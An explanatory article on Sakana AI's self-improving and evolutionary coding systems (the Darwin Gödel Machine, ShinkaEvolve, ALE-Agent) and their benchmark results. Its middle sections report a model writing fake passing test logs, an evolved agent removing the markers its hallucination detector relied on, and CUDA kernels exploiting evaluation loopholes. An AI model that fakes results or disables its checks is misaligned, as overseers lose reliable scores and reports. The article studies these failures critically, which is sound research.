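# Sakana AI's self-improving and evolutionary coding systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, ShinkaEvolve and ALE-Agent

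## How a program can improve itself by trial and selection

David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded Sakana AI, an artificial intelligence company in Tokyo, in July 2023. In 2025 it published three systems that use foundation models, which are large pretrained models such as Claude or GPT, to improve computer programs by repeated trial and selection. None of the systems retrains these models. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI built with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, modifies its own code. ShinkaEvolve modifies a program for a task that the user sets. ALE-Agent modifies its answers to problems from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site. In *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, Sakana AI counts all three as groundwork for the lab it opened in June 2026 to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's improvements make it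 better at producing further improvements.

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to that process because it is a program that improves itself. It is partly named after the Gödel machine, a much older design with stricter rules.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, now Sakana AI's chief scientific advisor, described a self-improving program in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The program may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

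The program has two parts, which run side by side. A problem solver, possibly a poor one at the start, deals with the outside world. A proof searcher works through candidate rewrites and candidate proofs about them. The programmer supplies the axioms for these proofs. They describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, what is known about the environment, which events count as reward, and what the program's own starting code is. They also state a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher then looks for a proof of one kind of statement:

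utility of making this rewrite now > utility of leaving the program as it is

Once it has a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite.

The right-hand side, the utility of leaving the program as it is, includes any better rewrite that the searcher might find later, because the search continues. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for an alternative, so Schmidhuber calls it globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. The comparison also covers the machine's later rewrites. A change that helped today but ruined the machine's ability to improve would lower its expected lifetime reward, so no proof in its favour would exist.

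Some useful proofs might be short. For example, if a rewrite would double the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, the machine only has to show that the rewrite would save more time over the machine's lifetime than it takes to make. The machine doesn't have to calculate its expected reward with and without the change.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a Gödel machine must skip some useful rewrites because it cannot prove that they help. A real machine, with limited time and memory, also misses rewrites whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber accepts both limits and argues that human programmers face them too.

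The machine faces a further difficulty when it replaces its own proof searcher, because it has to show that its successor will make good rewrites. The natural argument is that the successor will act only on what it has proved, which assumes that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove that assumption in general about itself.

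A program built around a foundation model faces an earlier problem, because nobody has a usable set of axioms for how a large neural network will respond to a changed prompt or an unfamiliar tool. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a new testing tool, a seemingly obvious improvement that may help a programming assistant in one setup but confuse it in another, depending on how its model was trained and what the task is. Schmidhuber's framework allows for uncertainty, because the proof can concern expected reward, but it still needs axioms from which that expectation follows, and a better theorem prover would not supply them.

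Practical Gödel machines did not exist when Schmidhuber wrote *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* in 2006. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, a 2013 interview with the research institute MIRI, the computer scientist Bas Steunebrink still described building one as ongoing work.

### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change to a program instead of requiring a proof that it is an improvement. It makes a change, runs the changed program on a set of programming tasks, and uses the resulting score, called the program's fitness, to decide what to build on next.

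The program is a coding agent, which lets a foundation model read, write and run code through tools. Self-improvement changes the agent's scaffold, which is the code around the model (its prompts, its tools and the workflow that determines when the model does what), but leaves the model itself unchanged. A new scaffold might let the model edit a few lines of a file instead of having to replace the whole file, or might have it write several solutions and pick one.

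Zhang and colleagues chose coding agents because rewriting a coding agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at rewriting itself. The same test can then stand for both abilities. They acknowledge that this is an assumption. It is plausible for editing files correctly, but less obviously true for deciding which change is worth making, which a score for repairing other people's software does not measure directly.

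Schmidhuber had tried testing before he turned to proofs. In the 1990s, he and his colleagues built learners that modified their own learning rules. A procedure called the success-story algorithm periodically reviewed the learner's history and undid any self-modification that had not been followed by faster accumulation of reward. Schmidhuber considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because measured success does not show that a change was the best one available.

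That objection also applies to the Darwin Gödel Machine. A test covers only the tasks in it, and the result depends partly on luck. A program that accepts only changes that raise its score can also get stuck at a local optimum, a version that no small change improves even though much better versions exist. Zhang and colleagues address this last problem by keeping an archive of earlier agents, from which the system produces new ones. The archive includes agents that score worse than their parents.

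### Why keep the worse versions

The case for keeping them comes from research on open-ended search, which keeps varied and even inferior solutions because they may lead to better ones later. Researchers in this field call these intermediate solutions stepping stones.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate the problem with a Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers directly apart fails. To get free, one must first push them together, which looks like a step backwards. A scoring rule that rewarded only the distance between the fingers would reject this necessary move. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive.

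They tested this on simulated robots in mazes. An evolutionary algorithm bred the neural networks that steered the robots, and only the reward differed between conditions. One version rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal. Another, which they called novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded robots for finishing somewhere that earlier robots had not. One hard maze had dead ends that ran close to the goal, so a robot had to move away from the goal before it could reach it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 3 of 40, about as often as choosing parents at random, which succeeded in 4.

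However, novelty is a useful guide only when there aren't too many pointless ways to be new. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, a robot could always find somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and the goal-based version succeeded in 2.

Kenneth Stanley gave another example at a Santa Fe Institute workshop in 2014. People had bred a picture of a skull by repeatedly choosing pictures they found interesting. An algorithm that instead rewarded resemblance to the finished skull did badly even after 30,000 generations, because the earlier pictures that led to the skull did not look like skulls.

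Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, makes the same argument about technology. Paying engineers to build devices that heated food faster would not have produced the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. But Clune also thinks that novelty alone is not enough. He favours methods that keep many different types of solution, improve each type separately, and let a solution developed for one purpose replace the existing solution for another if it works better. He later became one of the two senior authors on the Darwin Gödel Machine paper.

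The Darwin Gödel Machine borrows selectively from this work. It keeps every agent that still works and gives each some chance of becoming a parent. Unlike novelty search, it takes the score into account, and it does not sort agents into types. Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so whether coding agents resemble it is an empirical question.

### The loop

A run starts with a single, deliberately simple agent. It has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. The main experiments ran for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent.

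1. **Choose a parent.** The system draws an agent from the archive at random, with odds that depend on its score and on how many working children it already has.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate foundation model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the parent's attempted solution and the test results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up in the form of a software feature request.
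3. **Edit the code.** The parent receives this request and carries it out on its own codebase. The edited copy is the child.
4. **Test the child.** On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and requests from public software projects, the child first attempts 10 tasks. If it shows that it can edit code, it attempts 50 more. Children that solve over 40% of these 60 tasks and rank among the two best in the archive go on to another 140.
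5. **Keep or discard it.** The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase. Its score does not matter at this point.

In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new agents passed that last check. The rest had damaged themselves too badly to solve tasks or produce children.

During the diagnosis step for SWE-bench, o1 sees the benchmark's private tests, which the agent does not see while it works on a task. In principle, o1 could pass on hints about particular answers. Zhang and colleagues prompt it for improvements that would help on any project, and they report that they read through logs and code changes and found no solutions tailored to specific tests.

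An agent in the archive can become better at carrying out a proposed change, but it cannot change the prompt that tells o1 how to diagnose failures, the rule for choosing parents, or the rules for what enters the archive. It also cannot change the foundation model's weights, the numbers set during training. Zhang and colleagues leave modifying these parts to future work. The Darwin Gödel Machine can therefore change considerably less of itself than its namesake, whose proof searcher is part of the code it may rewrite.

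### How the system chooses a parent

The selection rule has to favour good agents without spending the whole run on them. It gives each agent a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent's score is the fraction of tasks it solves. Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Agents with a perfect score cannot be selected.

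The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and passes through one half at a score of 0.5. Raising a score from 0.20 to 0.30 multiplies this factor by about 2.5, but the curve flattens at the top, so raising a score from 0.80 to 0.90 increases the factor by only about 3%. The second factor halves an agent's weight after its first working child and cuts it to a fifth of its original value after four.

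Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 0.50 | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |

C has the best score, but B is by far the most likely parent. Without its four children, C would have a weight of 0.5 and about a 61% chance of being chosen. Even A, which solves only a fifth of the tasks, is chosen in about one draw out of nine.

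Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, though it does not compare what the agents do. Two nearly identical agents each get the full bonus if neither has children. Only working children count against the bonus, so an agent whose children are all broken keeps its full weight, and the system may select it repeatedly. The weighting takes little computation, and ShinkaEvolve uses a version of it.

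There is some evidence that building on weaker agents helps. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that some weaker ancestors introduced features on which much better descendants depended. The line leading to the best SWE-bench agent twice passed through an agent that scored below its parent. Zhang and colleagues also ran a variant that always built on the best scorer, and it reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, against 50.0% for the full system. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the variant scored 30.0% and the full system 38.0%. Three Polyglot runs of the full system varied by only a couple of points, so luck in a single run probably doesn't explain the whole Polyglot gap.

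## The Darwin Gödel Machine: what it achieved and how it cheated

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, the initial agent solved 20.0% of its SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 50.0%. Over 80 iterations, the updated 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both edited the agents' code and powered the agents during tests. Zhang and colleagues report that the run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. A second run, on the Polyglot benchmark, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

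### The two benchmarks

The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a problem that someone reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that the project's developers later fixed. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the agent's solution must pass two sets of tests, which the agent can't see. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second checks that unrelated functions still work.

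Testing an agent on 60 of these tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $350, so Zhang and colleagues never used more than 200 of the 500. The first 60, which every working agent attempted, come only from Django, a web framework, and Sphinx, a documentation generator.

Polyglot tasks come in six languages, including C++, Java and Rust, and mostly require the agent to write a solution from scratch in a single file. The developer of Aider, a well-known coding agent, uses the benchmark to test it. The agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini for these tasks, and 60 tasks cost about $5.

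The Polyglot run scored agents on a sample of at most 50 tasks. The best agent solved 38.0% of the sample but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. Some drop was likely, because picking the highest scorer out of dozens of agents favours those that got lucky on the sample. The 50.0% on SWE-bench may be somewhat high for the same reason, though a sample of 200 tasks leaves less room for luck.

On the same SWE-bench tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. It did worse than the best closed-source agents on SWE-bench, but far better than Aider on Polyglot.

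### What changed in the agent

The starting agent could only view or overwrite whole files. Its descendants could also view selected lines and replace one piece of text with another. In agent 24, an ancestor of many later agents, the replacement works only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise the tool returns an error, which keeps the model from changing the wrong passage. Claude wrote tests for the new tool in the same edit.

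The agent also changed its workflow to make several attempts at a task, consider earlier attempts when starting a new one, and have a foundation model pick the best result.

People who build coding agents already knew these techniques. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes similar editing tools, which the research group gives to the models it tests and other developers often adopt. The foundation models' training data may well have included these techniques. Still, nobody specified which tools to add, and the system had to get each one working in its own code.

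### How much self-modification contributed

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see how much each contributed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Cost of SWE-bench run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | about $22,000 |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | about $10,000 |
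| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | about $10,000 |

The version in the third row tests the effect of self-modification. The starting agent edits all the others, so the program making the edits never improves. This version still reached 39.0%, so the search without self-modification accounts for about 19 of the 30 points gained, and letting agents edit themselves accounts for about 11.

Better editing tools could account for much of even the 11-point difference. The starting agent has to overwrite whole files, which invites mistakes, and only 32.5% of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. Zhang and colleagues did not test a fixed modifier with good hand-built tools, which would have shown whether self-modification does more than provide better editing tools.

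The versions also ran for the same number of iterations, but the full run cost more than twice as much as the run with a fixed modifier. This is probably in part because the full run produced more working agents, which go through more tests, and better agents, which tend to cost more to run. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is worth the extra money, and progress with the fixed modifier did slow down early. But they did not test how far that version would get with another $12,000. They report repeated runs of the full system only for Polyglot, so the exact size of the gap on SWE-bench is uncertain.

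The archive made a larger difference. Without it, the system always builds on its latest working agent, so one bad change handicaps every later agent. The score in that setup barely rose above the starting 20.0%. Most of the difference came from keeping old versions, and sometimes building on weaker agents added the last 10 points.

### Do the improvements carry over?

A scaffold that had merely adapted to the habits of one foundation model would be of little use once a better model came out. Zhang and colleagues therefore put different models into the starting scaffold and the best evolved one:

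| Benchmark | Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The first result is impressive because the evolved scaffold tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. In the starting scaffold, this newer model had done no better than the one used in the original run.

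On Polyglot, however, the gains are little more than one point. Zhang and colleagues read these results as further evidence that the improvements generalise, which seems too strong a conclusion from such small gains. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original scaffold raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly above the score that o3-mini reached after 80 iterations of evolution. Much of what evolution found on Polyglot may have been fixes for problems that o3-mini had with the starting scaffold.

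The researchers also tested agents on benchmarks other than the ones they had evolved on. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a smaller gain over the initial agent's 20.0%. Another run used only Python tasks from Polyglot, and its best agent also did well in languages that were not used in the search.

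The agent evolved on SWE-bench did well on Polyglot, which also eases the worry that o1 passed on hints from SWE-bench's hidden tests. This is stronger evidence than the researchers' own reading of the logs and code changes, because code written to satisfy particular Django tests would not help with a C++ exercise. It doesn't rule out a milder effect, in which general changes happened to suit the way SWE-bench grades. The final score also comes from tasks the system used throughout the search, since the experiment set none aside.

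### What has become of SWE-bench Verified

By September 2026 Epoch AI had labelled SWE-bench Verified "flawed". OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI had asked experienced engineers to examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, about a sixth of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes that the description did not specify.

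OpenAI also found that three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce details of some tasks and their solutions, so the models must have seen them in training. It published one example from each model, and all three tasks are among the 200 that Zhang and colleagues used.

This doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet remembered the same answers. If it did, they would have helped the starting agent as well as its descendants, although a better editing tool might make a remembered fix easier to write down. Remembered answers would therefore make the 50.0% a less reliable measure of programming ability, but would affect the comparison between agents less.

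Passing the tests also doesn't mean a fix is good enough for a project to accept. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers of three of the projects, including Sphinx, review AI-written fixes that had passed, and they would have rejected many of them. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

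### Faked test logs

On long tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one log that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, it listed six tests for a Django task, marked them all as passed, gave a running time of 0.001 seconds and explained why they were so fast, although no test had run.

The invented output became part of the transcript that the model read at its next step. Sakana AI reports that the agent later acted as if its code had passed the tests.

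A fake log cannot raise an agent's score, because SWE-bench runs its own tests on the finished code. It is more likely to lower the score, by leading the agent to stop before the code works. Sakana AI's description of this as the system hacking its reward function therefore doesn't fit very well. The fault was in the foundation model, which the Darwin Gödel Machine does not retrain. The scaffold could still catch the fault, and Zhang and colleagues set up a separate run to see whether the system would find a way to do that.

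### The agent that removed the markers

This run lasted 150 iterations and tested each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, because Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a model that invents tool use on one task will probably do so on others. An agent's fitness now depended on avoiding such inventions rather than on solving the tasks. For each task, it could earn up to one point for a log without invented tool use and, if the log was clean, up to one more for using tools in all of its calls to the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

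To detect invented tool calls, the scaffold put special markers in the transcript whenever a tool actually ran. A model that imitated earlier tool calls would tend to copy the markers too, so the detector searched for them in the text the model had written.

Agent 96 scored 1.67, or 5 points out of a possible 6, without tampering with the test. Its lineage first improved the record of tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a supposed tool call from the model's text if no tool had run. Such a filter can keep invented results out of what the model reads next, but it does not stop the model from inventing them.

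Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line. Despite instructions not to change the markers, the second modification replaced them with a new format for recording a tool's name, input and result. The model still made up tool calls, but it now had no markers to copy, so the detector found none in its text.

Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They had expected something like it. Agents did it more often when they could see the detector's code, so the researchers hid that code while the agents modified themselves. This makes it harder to write an edit aimed at the detector. But the agents could still change the code that contained the markers. Because an edit that disables the detector by accident earns the same score as one designed to do so, a search over many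 edits can find one that works even if nothing in the system represents why.

For the same reason, the case does not establish intent. A comment in agent 114's new code describes the edit as a switch from text markers to a structured format, as a programmer might describe routine tidying. The edit did break an explicit instruction, but foundation models also break instructions when they gain nothing by it. The higher rate of hacking when agents could see the detector is more suggestive, since some of those edits may have targeted it. But an agent that can see the detector's code also has more chances to damage it by mistake. Reasoning about the detector in the logs would be better evidence, as would a comparison showing that agents removed the markers less often when this did not affect their score, but Zhang and colleagues report neither. Selection for a flawed measure is enough to explain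 why the agent that had disabled the test ranked above the one that had made real progress.

None of this was visible in the score. But the archive stores every agent's code and ancestry, so the researchers could compare agent 114 with its parent and see what had changed. Sakana AI says this traceable lineage made the hack easy to detect, but concedes that preventing such attempts needs more work. Someone still has to read the changes, which would take much longer for a lineage with dozens of large edits than for one with two.

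The other safeguards limited the harm a bad agent could do, but did not make the tests harder to fool. The agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can do to the computer around it. They had strict time limits and restricted internet access, and could modify only their own Python code. Zhang and colleagues mention that an unmodifiable component could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. Agent 114 could not have altered markers kept inside such a component.

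### An earlier case: the AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI had a similar problem in February 2025, three months before it published the Darwin Gödel Machine, and some of that earlier cheating was discovered only after it had published the results. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) presented a system that evolves CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. They tested it on 250 operations from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. On the 186 operations where it at least matched PyTorch's speed, the median speed-up was 1.52 times, and they reported speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations.

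Outsiders soon tried to confirm the speed-ups and failed. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels noticed that the system had exploited the evaluation code. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reports that Sakana AI had already found that the system was reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run and had discarded some early test results. In a later statement, the company confirmed that a memory exploit had let the system avoid the correctness check in some cases, said it had found other exploits, and apologised.

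In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a revised system on 200 of the original tasks (*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with loopholes. Some kernels had appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster by exploiting those loopholes. The replacement benchmark tests kernels with varied starting values and input sizes, so a kernel that works for only one test case is more likely to fail.

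## ShinkaEvolve and ALE-Agent: evolving programs for set problems

Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve in September 2025. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it creates new programs from those in an archive, but its own code stays the same. The user supplies a simple first program, with markers around the part that may change, and a script that runs and scores each candidate. ShinkaEvolve rejects any edit that changes code outside the markers. A candidate therefore can't disable its test by editing it, as agent 114 did, but it can still exploit a flaw in the test.

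In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) mainly wanted to improve sample efficiency, meaning how few candidate programs a system must test to reach a good solution. They compare their system with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from earlier in 2025 that also uses language models to evolve programs. Google did not release AlphaEvolve's code, and Lange and colleagues say that systems of this kind typically need thousands of tests. ShinkaEvolve borrows several of AlphaEvolve's parts, including the markers.

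### How ShinkaEvolve produces new programs

ShinkaEvolve divides its archive into separate populations, called islands, that start from the same program. It picks parents from within an island, so one early success can't take over the whole search. Programs can occasionally move between islands, but each island's best program stays where it is.

To make a new program, ShinkaEvolve picks an island at random, then picks a parent from it using a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's weighting. A foundation model receives the parent, its score and a few other programs from the archive, some chosen for their high scores and some at random. The model may edit a few passages, rewrite everything between the markers, or combine the parent with another program.

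Many of these edits change very little, so testing them would be wasteful. ShinkaEvolve therefore uses an embedding model, which converts each program into a list of numbers so that similar programs get similar lists. If a new program's similarity to any other on its island exceeds 0.95, out of a maximum of 1, a foundation model judges whether the difference is meaningful. If it isn't, ShinkaEvolve discards the program without testing it.

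ShinkaEvolve can also learn which foundation models to use. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find out which of several slot machines pays best while still playing them. The rule favours models whose edits have earned high rewards so far, with a bonus for models it has rarely tried. The reward for an edit is

reward = exp(max(gain, 0)) − 1

The gain is the new program's score minus the higher of its parent's score and the first program's score. An edit that makes the program worse earns zero, the same as one that changes nothing, so models lose little by trying something risky. A gain of 1 earns about 1.7 and a gain of 2 earns about 6.4, which favours models that occasionally produce a large improvement. This effect nearly disappears for small gains, where 0.1 earns 0.105 and 0.2 earns 0.221.

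Every few generations, another model reads the recent results and writes recommendations, which ShinkaEvolve adds to the prompts for later edits.

### Packing 26 circles

The best-known test is to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1 so that they don't overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve evolved a program that searches for an arrangement, rather than evolving the arrangement directly.

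The best program started with the circles in a spiral and then adjusted them with a standard optimisation method. It used simulated annealing to escape poor arrangements, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. Annealing also keeps some changes that make the arrangement worse, but fewer as the search goes on.

| Solution | Sum of radii |
|---|---|
| Best before AlphaEvolve | 2.634 |
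| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.63598 |

The first two figures come from Lange, Imajuku and Cetin's award entry for *ShinkaEvolve*. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve by about 0.00012, or less than 0.005%. It needed only about 150 tests, which is more important than the margin.

The 150-test run used a checker that tolerated errors of up to one millionth. Shrinking every radius by a hundred-millionth makes the solution exact and barely changes the sum. But when Lange and colleagues repeated the search with AlphaEvolve's exact checker, it took more tests to reach a similar result, 2.635978. The count also leaves out the model calls used to judge novelty and write recommendations. Those calls matter less when each test takes a lot of compute, for example when it involves training a neural network.

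Lange and colleagues used circle packing to measure what each part of ShinkaEvolve contributes. Always choosing the best program as the parent worked well at first but soon stalled, while weighted selection kept producing better programs. Always modifying the first program did worst. Filtering out near-duplicates by similarity score helped a lot, but using a model as a second check added little.

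The evidence for the bandit rule is weaker. The paper's text calls the rule's advantage over choosing models at random significant, but the caption to the same results says it "slightly improves" performance. The single-model comparison used the small model GPT-5 nano, so it doesn't show whether a mixture beats one strong model. Some of the main tests also left out part of the system, with the run on mathematics problems omitting the bandit rule and the run on AtCoder problems omitting the duplicate filter.

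### A maths scaffold and a training rule

In the second test, ShinkaEvolve evolved a scaffold for solving problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Each candidate scaffold could call GPT-4.1 nano up to ten times per problem, and its score came from three attempts at the 30 problems from 2024.

After 75 generations, the best scaffold used seven calls. Three generated solutions in different styles, three more reviewed each solution sceptically, and the last combined the results. This scaffold beat both a single call and a majority vote, and it also helped three other OpenAI models. It improved scores more on the 2025 problems than on those from 2023. Lange and colleagues suggest that the models had seen the 2023 problems in training, which would have left less room for improvement. ShinkaEvolve evolved a scaffold in this test, as the Darwin Gödel Machine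 does, but a better mathematics scaffold does not improve ShinkaEvolve itself.

The third test concerned training foundation models. Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each token (a piece of text such as a word) to a few of many specialised subnetworks. Without correction, the router may overuse some experts and underuse others. Developers therefore add a load-balancing loss, which penalises uneven use, but too strong a penalty prevents the experts from specialising.

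ShinkaEvolve started from a widely used version of this penalty. To test each candidate, it trained a model with 556 million parameters on about 2 billion tokens and scored it on prediction error plus imbalance. This is expensive, so the search ran for only 30 iterations. The winning candidate kept the old penalty and added a new term for each layer:

extra penalty = 0.1 × s × sum over experts of max(0, 0.001 − share of tokens)

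With 64 experts, an even share would be about 0.016, so the term affects only experts that receive almost nothing. The old penalty can be low even when a few experts receive this little. The factor s rises from 0.5 to 1.5 as the router concentrates on fewer experts. Once every expert has its minimum share, the extra penalty is zero.

Lange and colleagues then trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens, using three different weights for the penalty. The new version did better than the old one on seven benchmarks, and its advantage grew with the weight. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* reports an average gain of 1.73% in task performance and a 5.81% reduction in inefficient routing. These results show that the rule works on a larger model than the one used in the search, but the two models had similar designs. Lange and colleagues also note that the training was still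 short, and leading models train on far more data.

In each of these tests, people had to choose the objective and write the code that measured it. Lange and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the need for an objective that can be expressed as a number. For future work, they suggest systems that set their own objectives.

### Speeding up a human team's solver

ShinkaEvolve also helped Team Unagi in the 2025 ICFP Programming Contest, an international competition that allows any tools, including AI. Akiba (2025), a Sakana AI researcher who competed on the team, describes how they used it. The task was to map a maze from ambiguous clues with as few queries as possible. The team translated the clues into a logical formula and used a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make such a formula true. This worked but took too long on large mazes.

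The team gave ShinkaEvolve the code they had written to generate the formula, with the solver's running time as the score to minimise. After 320 trials, which cost about $60, the time for a maze with 18 rooms had fallen from 2.86 to 0.44 seconds. For 24 rooms it fell from 127 to 13 seconds, and mazes with 30 rooms became practical for the first time.

The most useful change added an intermediate step to the formula. The team's version directly encoded which door in one room led to which door in another. The new version first encoded which room a door led to, so the solver could work out how the rooms were connected before dealing with individual doors. The programmers understood why this helped and later used the same idea by hand on another problem.

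Team Unagi won the contest. In their award entry, Lange and colleagues say that ShinkaEvolve gave the team a decisive advantage. The speed-up clearly helped on large mazes, but nobody knows how the team would have placed without it. Akiba also credits the overall strategy, the other code and the testing tools, all of which came from people.

### AtCoder's heuristic contests

In the ICFP contest, people chose the approach and ShinkaEvolve improved one part of it, whereas ALE-Agent has to choose the approach and write the whole program itself. Sakana AI designed it for the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, which usually attract around 1,000 participants, often including professionals. Each contest sets one optimisation problem, such as planning delivery routes, for which nobody can compute the best possible answer. Participants write a program that must find a good answer within a few seconds, and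 they can keep submitting better versions. Short contests last about four hours and long ones last one or two weeks.

Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) worked with AtCoder to turn 40 past contests into a benchmark, *ALE-Bench*. An AI system can run test cases and revise its program, as a human participant would. The benchmark converts the system's final rank into a performance score, usually between 0 and 3500. The average human participant scores about 1260.

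The first version of ALE-Agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro and added two things to a basic loop of writing and testing. Its prompts included expert advice on standard techniques such as simulated annealing. It also searched more widely: it generated several new programs at once from each promising one and continued from the best, while keeping alternatives that might pay off later. Imajuku and colleagues tested these additions on ten problems:

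| Version | Overall performance | Short contests | Long contests | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 1167 | 1121 | 1213 | $7.64 |
| With expert advice | 1264 | 1448 | 1079 | $11.12 |
| With advice and wider search | 1879 | 2285 | 1474 | $100.33 |

The wider search made by far the largest difference and put ALE-Agent in the top 6.8% of human participants. It also cost nine times as much, because the agent wrote about 1,000 programs per problem. Imajuku and colleagues did not give the simpler versions the same budget, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better search rather than more attempts. Results were weaker on long contests partly because every run stopped after four hours.

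ShinkaEvolve's fourth test started from these ALE-Agent programs. It ran for 50 generations on each of the ten problems and raised performance by an average of about 2.3%. The largest success came on a problem about drawing a fence around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. ALE-Agent's program would have come fifth in the original contest, and the improved version would have come second. One change made the program find a fish on the wrong side of the fence and move the nearest edge to correct it.

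On most problems, however, the evolved programs stayed close to ALE-Agent's algorithms, even where the best human solutions were much better. Lange and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve overfits to its starting program. If so, its archive is not preserving fundamentally different approaches as well as it was meant to. Other methods have since done better on the fish problem. Wizwand's *Heuristic Competitive Programming on AtCoder Heuristic Contest 039* lists two, SimpleTES and TTT-Discover, that had beaten the best human score by April 2026.

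### From 21st place to first

With AtCoder's permission, ALE-Agent also entered live contests. According to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, ALE-Agent came 154th in one contest and then 21st out of more than 1,000 entrants in AHC047, on 18 May 2025. During AHC047, it rose from 82nd place by finding better changes for simulated annealing to try.

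Much of ALE-Agent's advantage came from the number of programs it could try. A person might revise a program a dozen times in four hours, while ALE-Agent could produce hundreds or thousands of candidates. But it sometimes failed to fix bugs, repeatedly exceeded the time limit, or kept polishing code that had little effect on the score. It also did poorly when simulated annealing was the wrong approach.

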